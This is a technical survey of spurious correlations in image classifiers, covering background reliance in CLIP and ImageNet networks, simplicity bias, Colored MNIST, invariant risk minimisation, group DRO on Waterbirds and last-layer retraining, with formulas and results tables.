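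The selection of images matters even more. For each animal, Wang and colleagues chose the two backgrounds between which one CLIP model's accuracy differed most. Suppose two models depend on backgrounds equally, but one has particular trouble with vultures in trees and the other with vultures on the ground. If the pictures are chosen using the first model's results, the test will include vultures in trees and the first model will look worse. The CLIP model used for selection did lose more accuracy, 30.2 points, than other CLIP models of the same design, which lost 22 to 24. Wang and colleagues intended this bias, and they excluded that model's design and training data from their analysis of the effects of scale. The comparison therefore shows that CLIP models share weaknesses that ImageNet networks have to a lesser degree, but it doesn't show which group relies on backgrounds more overall.

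They also proved that a simplified, linear version of CLIP will use the background if the background predicts the caption strongly enough and is less noisy than the object. The proof's assumptions resemble those of the two-cue example, with captions in place of labels. In a further experiment, they trained CLIP models on pictures whose background colour usually indicated the class, and these models were no more robust than models given ordinary supervised training.

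### Comparing corruption scores with background reliance

Five of the ImageNet networks in the CounterAnimal tests also appear in Hendrycks and Dietterich's ImageNet-C tests. These five allow a small, direct check of whether a network with a good corruption score relies less on spurious cues.

| Network | mCE | Error on clean images (%) | Easy group (%) | Hard group (%) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
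| AlexNet | 100.0 | 43.5 | 59.6 | 39.2 | 20.3 |
| VGG-11 | 93.5 | 31.0 | 73.4 | 56.1 | 17.3 |
| VGG-19 | 88.9 | 27.6 | 77.8 | 61.7 | 16.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 84.7 | 30.2 | 74.4 | 56.1 | 18.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 23.9 | 81.4 | 66.1 | 15.4 |

Networks with a lower mCE tended to lose less accuracy on the uncommon backgrounds, but ResNet-18 lost more than either VGG network despite having a lower mCE. Error on clean photographs predicts the order of the losses slightly better than mCE does. This suggests that general accuracy could account for the link between mCE and the losses, but the comparison covers only five networks, all of them old, so it can't confirm this. ResNet-50, which has the lowest mCE of the five, still lost more than 15 points.

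### How much of the loss comes from the background

A polar bear photographed on grass may also be dirtier, further away or in a different pose than one on snow, and each of these could make it harder to recognise. To see how much the background contributes, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, cut the animals out of CounterAnimal's photographs and placed them on plain grey. If the backgrounds had caused the whole difference in recognition between the two groups, removing them should have eliminated it.

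For a ViT-L/14 version of CLIP, the difference shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points. The background therefore seems to account for somewhat less than half of it, and the animals in the hard group also seem inherently harder to recognise. In the same test with AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that accepts an outline showing where to look, the difference shrank only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. That result is weaker evidence because AlphaCLIP still receives the whole picture and can use the background. In both tests, the program used the correct label to help select the cut-out, but a method that did not use the label gave almost the same result on plain grey, 8.8 points.

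Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, attribute even less to the background. They argue that a loss of accuracy mixes reliance on the background with other problems, especially confusion between similar classes, such as jaguars and cheetahs. To separate them, they group the patches of a picture into clusters that CLIP represents in similar ways. They then prevent CLIP from using one cluster at a time and measure how much worse the picture matches the label:

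\[
\Delta s_k = \cos(z, t) - \cos(z_k, t)
\]

Here \(z\) is CLIP's representation of the whole picture, \(z_k\) its representation without cluster \(k\), and \(t\) its representation of the label. A large drop means the cluster was important. The researchers count a mistake as background-driven if the important clusters of the misclassified picture lie mostly on the background.

By this method, ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but the proportion attributed to the background was nearly the same, at 6.2% and 7.3%. If these are shares of the mistakes, background-driven mistakes rose from about 2.0% of the easy photographs to 3.4% of the hard ones, which accounts for 1.4 points of the 14.5-point rise in total error. About 60% of the mistakes on CounterAnimal were confusions between similar classes.

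This estimate is probably too low, because a background can cause an error even when the model relies mostly on the animal. Suppose a bird's plumage narrows the choice to two species, and the water behind it leads the model to pick the wrong one. Agarwal and colleagues' method would count this as a confusion between similar classes, although the model might have classified the bird correctly on a plain background. Rubinstein and colleagues removed the background, which detects this kind of influence and may be why they found a larger effect.

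Agarwal and colleagues also built a dataset, COVAR, in which they vary one thing at a time. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to put every object in 20 settings, such as a beach, a railway track and a kitchen. They then altered each of the 33,000 pictures in 11 further ways, such as changing its scale, viewpoint or cropping, which brought the total to 396,000. They evaluated 18 versions of CLIP on the dataset.

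When only the background changed, ViT-B/16's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 points compared with the original photographs. It barely fell for a few classes but dropped by more than 50 points for others. Because the same object appears in every setting, the loss cannot be explained by some animals being harder to recognize, as it might be in CounterAnimal. But the editing model may have altered the objects slightly or left traces in the images, and COVAR has no control like ImageNet-9's, which pastes objects onto backgrounds from the same class, so the loss cannot be attributed entirely to reliance on the background.

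### Backgrounds at increasing distances

ImageNet-9 compares only matching and random backgrounds. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) measured what happens as the background becomes gradually less related to the object. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled the holes with scenery, and inserted objects from up to 918 classes.

To measure how far apart two classes are, they used the weights \(u_i\) with which a trained classifier recognises class \(i\):

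\[
D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i \rVert\, \lVert u_j \rVert}
\]

The researchers averaged this distance over ten classifiers, after putting the values on a common scale. By this measure, a hen is close to other birds and far from a television. For all 35 models, including CLIP, accuracy fell steadily as the object's class became more distant from the background's original class, by 9 to 19 points in total. The trend remained after the researchers allowed for the object's size and position, and for visible edges around the cut-outs. However, the trend depended on how they measured distance. Distances based on a dictionary of word meanings or on CLIP's text representations produced different curves.

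The backgrounds alone also carried information about the object. Six representative models predicted the removed object's exact class, out of 1,000, in 13.3% of the empty scenes. About a quarter of their wrong predictions were among the 25 classes nearest to the correct one.

Bersch and colleagues looked inside one vision transformer to see how it failed. In some cases, many patches indicated the correct object but the network's final answer was wrong, although the correct class was nearly always among its five most probable answers. More of the lost accuracy came from pictures in which few patches indicated the object. An unrelated background therefore seems able to interfere with recognition of the object, as well as outweigh it in the final answer.

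CLIP can be less vulnerable to spurious cues than other models. *From What to How* (2025) reports that CLIP was better than linear classifiers at distinguishing real members of a class from pictures showing only a spurious cue, and that larger versions of CLIP did better still. The test pictures included 50 known artefacts of particular datasets, as well as failures discovered in CLIP itself. Together with CounterAnimal, this suggests that the ranking of web-trained and conventional models depends on which model's spurious cues the test contains.

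Models that answer questions about images can make a similar mistake by reporting an absent object because the scene usually contains it. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines this in LLaVA-1.6, Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5. In one procedure, the researchers remove an object from a picture and ask the model whether the object is there, so a "yes" can come only from the remaining scene, the question or traces of the removed object. The paper reports that training models to forget links between objects and backgrounds consistently reduced false reports of objects. This suggests that the links contributed to these errors, although some of the training also rewards the answer "no", which could make a model more cautious whatever the scene.

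*MVI-Bench* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test that includes larger commercial models. It compared 18 models on 624 pairs of similar pictures, one normal and one with a misleading visual cue. Among the models from 2025, GPT-5-Chat's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 61.0% on visual illusions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 86.5% to 54.8% when a mirror reflection could pass for a real object. The researchers had removed many pairs that were easy for two small models, so the losses are probably larger than they would be on a random selection. The results show that recent models can still fail when something in the scene suggests the wrong answer, although a reflection is not a spurious background.

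### Context as legitimate evidence

One objection to all these experiments is that backgrounds are useful. People use them too, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge, and may need them when an object is blurred or distorted. A person who sees a vague brown shape in a field is right to think of a cow before a camel. If a network does the same, a loss of accuracy on swapped backgrounds may only show that it was using good evidence, which the experimenter then made misleading.

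The objection is sound as far as it goes, but using context differs from letting it override a clearly visible object. The earlier example, in which 95% of cow pictures show grass and 95% of camel pictures show sand, makes the difference precise. Suppose that cows and camels are equally common in the collection, and that the ground and the animal's form provide independent evidence. For a camel on grass, the odds are

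\[
\frac{P(\text{camel})}{P(\text{cow})} = L_{\text{form}} \times \frac{0.05}{0.95} = \frac{L_{\text{form}}}{19},
\]

where \(L_{\text{form}}\) is how many times more likely the visible form is for a camel than for a cow. In a clear picture \(L_{\text{form}}\) might be 1,000. The odds are then about 53 to 1 in favour of a camel, and the grass makes no difference to the answer. In thick fog it might be only 3, and the odds become about 6 to 1 in favour of a cow. Both answers make the best use of the evidence in that collection, even though the second is wrong for this camel.

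A network that calls the clear picture a cow has given the grass too much weight or the animal too little. Calling the foggy picture a cow becomes a problem only when the network is used in a place where camels often graze on grass. The factor of 1/19 no longer holds there, and a network that still applies it will make avoidable mistakes.

The background gap can grow because a matching background helps or because a mismatched one misleads, and testing objects on plain backgrounds would help to separate these two kinds of reliance. In Bersch and colleagues' experiment, accuracy was 12 to 16 points lower for objects on black, white or random-noise backgrounds than for the original photographs. Matching scenery therefore probably helps, although part of the drop comes from the altered pictures looking unnatural. In some scenes, mostly human surroundings, accuracy rose as the object became less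 related to the background, so an unusual setting doesn't always mislead.

The clearest evidence of misplaced reliance on the background is that ResNet-50 classified up to half of the non-insect objects as insects when they were placed in plain view on an insect background. Xiao and colleagues did not test people on the same pictures, so they could not tell how often people would make this mistake. They expected people to rely on backgrounds less, because most ImageNet photographs contain an object that a person can recognise.

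## Colored MNIST and learning which cue to ignore

The researchers who pasted objects onto new backgrounds knew which part of each picture was the object, but a network in training has only pictures and labels. A very small example shows that these may not be enough for the network to learn which cue to ignore.

Suppose every training picture shows either a red square, labelled A, or a blue circle, labelled B. Labelling by shape and labelling by colour both fit all of these pictures, but they disagree on a red circle, which is B if the classes are shapes and A if they are colours. Whatever label a learning algorithm gives the red circle will be wrong for one of these two tasks. Adding more red squares would not help, because both rules label them correctly, so the choice between the rules has to depend on something other than the training data.

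Ye and colleagues call a dataset underspecified when several hypotheses describe it equally well, and they list this among the sources of spurious correlations. In most real datasets, the cue and the label match less strictly than in the squares and circles example. In the cows and camels example, five in every hundred cows stood on sand, and those pictures are evidence against labelling by the ground. But such exceptions can be too few to change what a network learns. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) cites earlier research which found that, across many areas of machine learning, models that perform equally well in training often behave differently in use.

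### A preference for simple cues

A network trained on the squares and circles will still give some answer for a red circle, because its design and training method favour some rules over others. The best-known such preference is simplicity bias, the tendency to use the simplest predictive feature even when a more reliable one exists. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with the task of telling swans from bears. A rule based only on colour gets nearly every picture right but fails on polar bears, while a more complex rule based on shape could be almost perfect.

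Shah and colleagues measured a feature's simplicity by counting the straight pieces in the boundary that a classifier needs to separate two classes using that feature alone. One piece is enough if all positive examples lie above zero and all negative ones below, while classes that alternate in five bands need four. They built artificial datasets in which every feature predicted the label perfectly but one was simpler than the rest, and found that networks used only the simplest.

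They found the same with pictures. Each image had a handwritten digit from MNIST stacked on a small photograph from CIFAR-10. Every image in one class paired a zero with a car, and every image in the other paired a one with a truck. The trained networks did no better than chance when the researchers swapped the digits between images at random, but swapping the vehicles instead hardly changed the results. The networks had ignored the vehicles, although the vehicles predicted the label as well as the digits did.

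In another dataset, noise meant that a network using only the simplest feature could reach at most 95% accuracy, while any one of the other features was enough for 100%. Networks still relied on the simplest feature, so they were less accurate even on new examples of the same kind. Neither adversarial training nor combining several networks solved the problem.

These results explain how a network could learn to identify a cow by the pasture instead of the animal, but they exaggerate what happens with ordinary photographs. The ImageNet networks in the ImageNet-9 tests recognised most objects on random backgrounds, so they had not ignored the objects. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that the evidence for extreme simplicity bias came from partly artificial datasets, because nobody had a general definition of a "feature".

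*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) proposes a frequency-based measure of simplicity bias that does not need specially built data, and argues that the bias plays different roles in different image tasks. The bias can help, since a preference for simple rules also keeps a network from fitting noise. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) summarises research finding that networks with random weights already favour simple functions, so the preference comes at least partly from their design. Changing the training algorithm alone may therefore not remove it.

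### Two environments of coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed supplying the missing information by keeping training data from different environments separate, such as photographs from different countries. If 80% of the cows stand on pasture in one country and 90% in another, the link between cow and pasture varies, while a cow's shape stays the same. A network could then learn to use only the cues that stay the same across environments.

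They tested the idea on Colored MNIST. To make it, they gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and the digits 5 to 9 another. They then flipped a random 25% of the labels, so that even a perfect reader of digits would be right only 75% of the time. Finally, they coloured each digit red or green so that colour agreed with the label in 90% of the pictures in one training environment, 80% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment.

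With the two training environments pooled, colour is right 85% of the time and the digit 75%. When they disagree, the odds in favour of colour are

\[
\frac{0.85 \times 0.25}{0.15 \times 0.75} \approx 1.9,
\]

so the most accurate rule always follows the colour. The digit never changes its answer. Standard training therefore has good reason to prefer colour here, even without any simplicity bias, and the rule it favours gets 10% right when the link reverses.

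Colour can be identified as the spurious cue because its reliability differs between the two environments. A network that predicts the label from colour should be 90% confident in one and 80% confident in the other, so no single confidence level is right in both. If it predicts from the digit's shape instead, 75% is the right confidence level in every environment.

### Invariant risk minimisation

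Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) turns this difference into a training objective. It divides the network into a representation \(\Phi\), which converts the picture into features, and a final classifier \(w\), which converts the features into an answer:

\[
\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e
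\]

Here \(R^e\) is the average penalty for wrong answers in training environment \(e\). Standard training would minimise the sum. The condition also requires the same classifier to be the best in every environment, given the features it receives. It fails if \(\Phi\) passes on the colour, because the best classifier then differs between the environments, but one classifier is best in both if \(\Phi\) passes on only the digit.

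This problem is too hard to solve directly for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the condition with a penalty:

\[
\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\lVert \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\rVert^2
\]

Now \(\Phi\) is the whole network and \(w\) is a single number, fixed at 1, that multiplies its output. The gradient measures whether the network would do better in environment \(e\) if it were slightly more or less confident, with all its outputs scaled up or down. The penalty is zero when no such change would help in any environment. \(\lambda\) sets the weight of the penalty relative to accuracy.

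A network that uses only colour and is 85% confident in every answer is underconfident in the 90% environment and overconfident in the 80% one. With log loss, its two squared gradients add up to about 0.015. A network that uses only the digit, with 75% confidence, has no gradient in either environment, but its log loss summed over the two is higher by about 0.28. The objective is therefore lower for the digit network than for this colour network only if \(\lambda\) is greater than about 19.

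The table gives the accuracies that Arjovsky and colleagues reported.

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Standard training on grey pictures | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule using only the digit | 75% | 75% |

The network with standard training scored far below chance in the test environment. Compared with that network, IRM was almost 17 points less accurate in the training environments and about 50 points more accurate in the test environment. IRM did not discard colour completely, since a network trained on grey pictures did better. But making the pictures grey required knowing that colour was the spurious cue, while IRM used only the division into environments.

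### Too few environments

Colored MNIST is a favourable case, with one spurious cue and two environments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed what happens when there are more cues. Their model generates each picture from core features, whose link with the label is the same in every environment, and spurious features, whose link varies. They assumed unlimited data, so any failure comes from the training objective.

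If pictures depend linearly on these features, IRM finds the right rule only when there are more environments than dimensions of spurious features. For example, suppose that photographs of cows contain two spurious cues, greenness and brightness, with equal noise on both. The cues average 3 and 1 for cows in one country, and 1 and 3 in another. For camels the signs are reversed. Each cue alone is more reliable in one country than in the other, so IRM would reject it. But the sum of the cues averages 4 for cows in both countries, with the same noise, so IRM would accept it as a stable feature. In a third country, where the cues average −2 and −2 for cows, the sum averages −4, which would wrongly indicate camels.

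A suitable third training environment would have exposed the sum. But photographs contain many possible spurious cues, and datasets rarely come from as many distinct environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues also proved that, with too few environments, a rule that uses only spurious features can satisfy IRM's condition and make fewer training errors than the best rule based on core features.

The result is worse for neural networks, which are not linear. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that uses only core features on pictures resembling the training environments and follows the rule learned by standard training on all others. It almost matches the ideal predictor on the training data, and its penalty is so small that telling the two apart could take exponentially many pictures. In a sufficiently different environment, it behaves like a network with standard training, and nearly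 all its answers are wrong if the spurious correlations reverse there. The construction proves that a bad solution can satisfy the objective, but not that training would find it.

IRM had also failed in experiments on simple images. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) describes another coloured version of MNIST, on which the original IRM program did no better than standard training, while removing the colour worked perfectly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports that the practical version of IRM also fails on variations of Colored MNIST, most clearly when colour is the stable cue and the digit is the spurious one.

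### A comparison under equal tuning

Every training method has settings that someone must choose, such as \(\lambda\). Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), two of the four researchers who proposed IRM, examined how much this choice matters. Their paper, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared standard training with eight methods designed for several environments, on seven datasets. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and test environment, and repeated the whole study three times, which required 45,900 networks.

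They also compared three ways of choosing among the 20 combinations. One uses held-out pictures from the training environments. Another holds out one whole training environment at a time. The last uses pictures from the test environment, which would not be available in practice. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this last option a valid way to compare methods. The table gives accuracy in the Colored MNIST test with reversed colours, and the average over all seven datasets.

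| Pictures used to choose the settings | Reversed colours: standard | Reversed colours: IRM | Seven datasets: standard | Seven datasets: IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the training environments | 10.0% | 10.1% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| From one held-out training environment | 10.0% | 10.0% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| From the test environment | 30.0% | 65.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

IRM came close to its original result on reversed colours only when the researchers chose its settings with pictures from the test environment. Held-out training pictures don't work for this because colour predicts the label more often than the digit does on those pictures too, so choosing the most accurate network means choosing one that uses colour. Choosing the settings therefore again requires the information that colour is spurious.

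Across the seven datasets, no method beat standard training by more than one point under any of the three procedures. IRM's small lead in the last row comes entirely from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets it averaged 69.0%, compared with 70.7% for standard training. One of the six is Beery and colleagues' set of wildlife-camera pictures, with each camera location as an environment. With settings chosen on the training environments, IRM classified 47.9% of these pictures correctly and standard training 47.2%, a difference within the margin of error.

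Standard training did so well partly because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network than most earlier studies, along with strong augmentation and careful tuning. Its results for four common datasets were better than any previously published. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz claim only that substantial improvements proved difficult on these datasets, not that the other methods can never help.

Arjovsky and colleagues had anticipated part of this outcome. They suggest that standard training has a good chance of working when people label the pictures, because the link between picture and label is then stable and has almost no exceptions. Colored MNIST lacks this advantage because some of its labels are flipped. Without the flips, the digit would predict the label every time and colour only 85% of the time, so the most accurate rule would ignore colour. Arjovsky and colleagues add that standard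 training can still go wrong with too few pictures, since spurious cues are often simpler than the real ones.

### How the amount of data changes the choice

All of these comparisons date from 2019 to 2021. In more recent work, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tried to predict when a network will switch from a simple spurious cue to a more complex core feature. They treat learning as compression. To record the labels of \(N\) pictures briefly, one can write down a rule and then the corrections for what it predicts badly. The best rule \(p\) minimises

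\[
L(p) + N \cdot D(p),
\]

where \(L(p)\) is the length of the rule in bits and \(D(p)\) is the average number of extra bits per picture caused by its imperfect predictions. A longer rule is worth its length only if there are enough pictures on which it saves bits. The core rule replaces the spurious one when

\[
N > \frac{L_{\text{core}} - L_{\text{spurious}}}{D_{\text{spurious}} - D_{\text{core}}}.
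\]

If the core rule takes 3,000 bits more and saves 0.3 bits per picture, for example, the switch comes at 10,000 pictures. More data can therefore end the reliance on a shortcut, but it can also do harm. A still longer rule might identify the camera that took each picture and use what is typical of that camera to improve its predictions. If this rule takes 20,000 bits more than the core rule and saves another 0.05 bits per picture, it becomes the best choice above 400,000 pictures, and it may then fail on pictures from a new camera. Between the two thresholds, the preference for simple rules keeps the camera rule from replacing the core rule.

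Marty and colleagues tested the theory on a version of Colored MNIST with an additional cue, a small watermark in the last column of pixels. The watermark has many patterns, which a network has to memorise to benefit from the cue. The researchers report that networks switched cues in the same order as an ideal compressor would. However, the images are artificial, and nobody knows how many bits each rule would take in a large photograph collection.

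The formula also shows when more data cannot help. For the red squares and blue circles, both rules predict perfectly, so the denominator is zero and no number of pictures is enough. In the pooled pictures of the original Colored MNIST, colour is simpler than the digit and predicts the label better, so more pictures would never make the digit the better choice.

### Sources of the missing information

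Separate environments can supply the information the data lack, but only if the spurious correlations vary between them. Arjovsky and colleagues note that two random halves of a collection are useless because every correlation is equally strong in both. Splitting the data by an arbitrary property can even create new spurious correlations. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text, still describes the method's success as dependent on this variation, and its experiments use environments built to provide it.

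Ye and colleagues describe methods that infer the environments when nobody has recorded them. These methods need some images that break the usual pattern, such as a few cows on sand. In a collection of only red squares and blue circles, colour and shape remain perfectly linked however the collection is divided.

People can also supply the information directly. One way is to label the spurious cue in each picture, such as whether the ground is grass or sand, so that a training method can give more weight to rare combinations of cue and class. Another is augmentation, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe as a way of removing features, since a network trained on randomly recoloured pictures can no longer use colour to predict the label. They add that augmentation improves results on new environments if the practitioner is lucky enough to choose alterations that cancel the spurious correlations.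 The right alterations depend on the task, because recolouring would remove real evidence from pictures of blood cells.

Pretraining gives a network information from other images, which made Burgert and colleagues' satellite classifiers rely less on texture and colour. It does not guarantee that a network will use the right cue, since CLIP still loses accuracy on unusual backgrounds. A network that has learned from captions to label both red and blue circles "circle" will probably label the red circle by its shape, which is correct only if the new task is also about shapes.

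## Waterbirds, UrbanCars and training with labelled cues

If people label the spurious cue in every training picture, a training method no longer has to guess which cue to ignore. The best-known test of such methods is Waterbirds. To make it, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. The water backgrounds are oceans and lakes, and the land backgrounds are forests. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background. Class and background together define four groups:

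| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

Worst-group accuracy is a network's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups. A network that used only the background would be right on 95% of pictures in these proportions, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

In the test set, half the birds of each kind are on land and half on water, so there are enough pictures to measure accuracy in the rare groups. To compute average accuracy, Sagawa and colleagues weight the groups by their share of the training set. The average therefore estimates accuracy on new pictures in which 95% of birds are still on the matching background.

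### Minimising the largest group loss

Standard training minimises the average loss, the penalty for wrong answers, and 56 pictures out of 4,795 hardly affect that average. Sagawa and colleagues instead minimised the loss of the group with the highest loss:

\[
\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)
\]

Here \(\theta\) is the network's weights, \(g\) is a group and \(n_g\) is the number of training pictures in that group. The method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), needs a group label for every training picture but not for new pictures.

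The algorithm gives each group an importance \(q_g\). After processing a picture from group \(g\), it multiplies \(q_g\) by \(e^{\eta \ell}\), where \(\ell\) is the loss on that picture and \(\eta\) is a small step size, and rescales all the importances to add up to 1. It then adjusts the network in proportion to \(q_g\). Suppose waterbirds on land have a loss of 1 and the other three groups have a loss of 0.1. With \(\eta = 0.01\), the importance of waterbirds on land grows from 25% to about 45% after 100 pictures from each group.

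Group DRO did not solve the problem with ordinary settings. A large network can fit every training picture, including all 56 waterbirds on land. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so group DRO has nothing left to correct. But the network may have memorised the 56 pictures without learning what waterbirds look like. Regularisation prevents this by keeping a network from fitting its training pictures too closely. Sagawa and colleagues tried making the penalty on large weights 10,000 times stronger than usual, and also tried stopping training after a single pass through the pictures. The table gives accuracy on the Waterbirds test set.

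| Regularisation | Average: standard training | Average: group DRO | Worst group: standard training | Worst group: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong weight penalty | 95.7% | 96.6% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 93.8% | 93.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Best settings found for each | 97.0% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 91.4% |

Regularisation helped group DRO but hurt standard training. A network that can't fit every picture will make some mistakes, and standard training puts them in the smallest group, where they add least to the average loss. With the strong penalty, the network trained the standard way got only 35.7% of its worst group right, even on the training pictures.

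The best group DRO result also uses a correction for group size. Small groups are easier to memorise, so their training loss is a poor predictor of their loss on new pictures. Sagawa and colleagues added \(C/\sqrt{n_g}\) to each group's loss, with \(C\) chosen on held-out pictures. At \(C = 2\), this adds 0.27 to the loss for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. With the strong penalty, the correction raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered the average from 96.6% to 93.7%.

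A simpler method, which trains the network on pictures from each group equally often, reached 88.0% accuracy in the worst group and 95.1% on average. Most of the improvement therefore comes from giving the rare groups more weight, rather than from the particular way group DRO does it.

Sagawa and colleagues also trained a network to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men, so gender is a spurious cue. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 47.8% to 88.9%, while average accuracy fell from 94.9% to 92.9%. The labels do not have to be perfect. When the researchers replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups, worst-group accuracy was still 78.9%, against a comparable figure of 86.7% with the correct labels.

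As in the two-cue example, giving up a useful cue lowers average accuracy on new pictures that have the same mix of backgrounds as the training set.

The Waterbirds results depend on tuning hyperparameters with a validation set in which each class is split evenly between backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning would be harder with a skewed set. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found the same difficulty with IRM on Colored MNIST.

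### Retraining only the last layer

Group DRO trains the whole network again. In 2022, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson showed in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that this is often unnecessary. The last layer of a classifier computes a weighted sum of the features from the earlier layers. The researchers investigated whether a network that relies on backgrounds lacks features for the bird or just gives them too little weight.

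They first trained a network on Waterbirds in the standard way and tested it on the same birds against plain grey. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on the normal pictures and 93.7% on grey. A network trained with no birds on the wrong background reached 94% on grey, compared with 38.4% on the normal pictures. A network trained only on birds against grey did hardly better, at 95.5%. The networks could therefore recognise the birds, but the backgrounds in the normal pictures caused them to misclassify some.

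The researchers also found that a network's class score for a whole picture is roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The earlier invented example of a rule that adds two cues therefore describes these networks fairly well.

Their remedy, deep feature reweighting, keeps the trained network and replaces its last layer. They pass held-out pictures with known groups through the network and record the features. They then form a balanced set by keeping every picture from the smallest group and drawing the same number at random from each other group, so that the background no longer predicts the bird. They fit a new last layer to this set by logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. They do this for ten random balanced sets and average the weights.

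The next table compares the results with those of group DRO and Just Train Twice (JTT), which does not use group labels for the training images.

| Method | Waterbirds: average | Waterbirds: worst group | CelebA: average | CelebA: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 98.1% | 74.9% | 95.3% | 46.9% |
| JTT | 93.3% | 86.7% | 88.0% | 81.1% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
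| Last layer retrained | 94.2% | 92.9% | 91.3% | 88.3% |

Retraining the last layer did about as well as group DRO and needed group labels only for the held-out pictures. But it trained on those pictures, while group DRO used them only to choose its settings. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer on a balanced part of the training set instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 90.2%, and average accuracy fell only from 98.1% to 97.0%. Retraining every layer from scratch on the small held-out set gave a worst-group accuracy of only 35.6%.

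JTT trains a first network, treats the pictures that network misclassifies as likely members of the rare groups, and gives them more weight when training a second. It still uses held-out pictures with group labels to choose its settings, as nearly all such methods did at the time. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has these labelled pictures should also train on them.

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, then asked whether group DRO produces better features. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for their standard network and 90.6% for their group DRO network. After they retrained both last layers the same way, the figures were 91.1% and 90%. Across six datasets of images and text, no special training method beat standard training by more than one or two points once the last layers had been retrained,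 so group DRO had mostly found better last-layer weights for much the same features.

### Features the network already had

Waterbirds results overstate what standard training learns from the dataset, because the networks in these experiments had already trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds. When Kirichenko and colleagues started from random weights instead, standard training classified only 6.9% of the worst group correctly, and retraining the last layer raised this only to 53.9%. A network trained on ImageNet alone, with only a new last layer trained for Waterbirds, reached 88.7%, so most of the ability to recognise these birds came from ImageNet.

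Izmailov and colleagues found an even clearer case in a large ConvNeXt, a convolutional network trained on the bigger ImageNet collection. It reached 94.0% before its earlier layers were trained on any Waterbirds pictures and 94.3% afterwards. That collection includes many of the same kinds of bird as classes, so the researchers advise against using Waterbirds as a main measure of how well a method learns features. CelebA is stronger evidence for standard training, since retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 39.8% to 85.0% even without ImageNet.

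The choice of network mattered more than the choice of special training method. Izmailov and colleagues tested 78 networks on Waterbirds, and those with higher average accuracy generally had higher worst-group accuracy after retraining. The best reached 97.2%. Vision transformers and convolutional networks did not differ noticeably in this respect.

Augmentation had a smaller effect. AugMix, which had improved ImageNet-C scores, also gave the best results on all four image datasets after retraining, though networks trained without augmentation did nearly as well on three of them. Erasing random rectangles worsened results on Waterbirds, possibly because a rectangle can cover a whole bird but rarely a whole background. An augmentation can therefore increase reliance on a spurious cue if it damages the core feature more than the cue.

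Reading a core feature from a network's output with a new last layer does not prove that the network learned that feature from its training task. Kirichenko and colleagues tested new last layers on the pictures in which Shah and colleagues had stacked a digit on a car or truck. When 1% or 5% of the training pictures broke the link between digit and vehicle, a new last layer recognised the vehicles almost as well as a network trained without digits. When the link was perfect, it did no better than a control network that had been trained only on the digits and then given a new last layer for the vehicles. The control got 61.4% right, where guessing would give 50%. The same control distinguished coats from dresses with 92.1% accuracy, so filters learned from digits evidently also capture a good deal of information about clothes.

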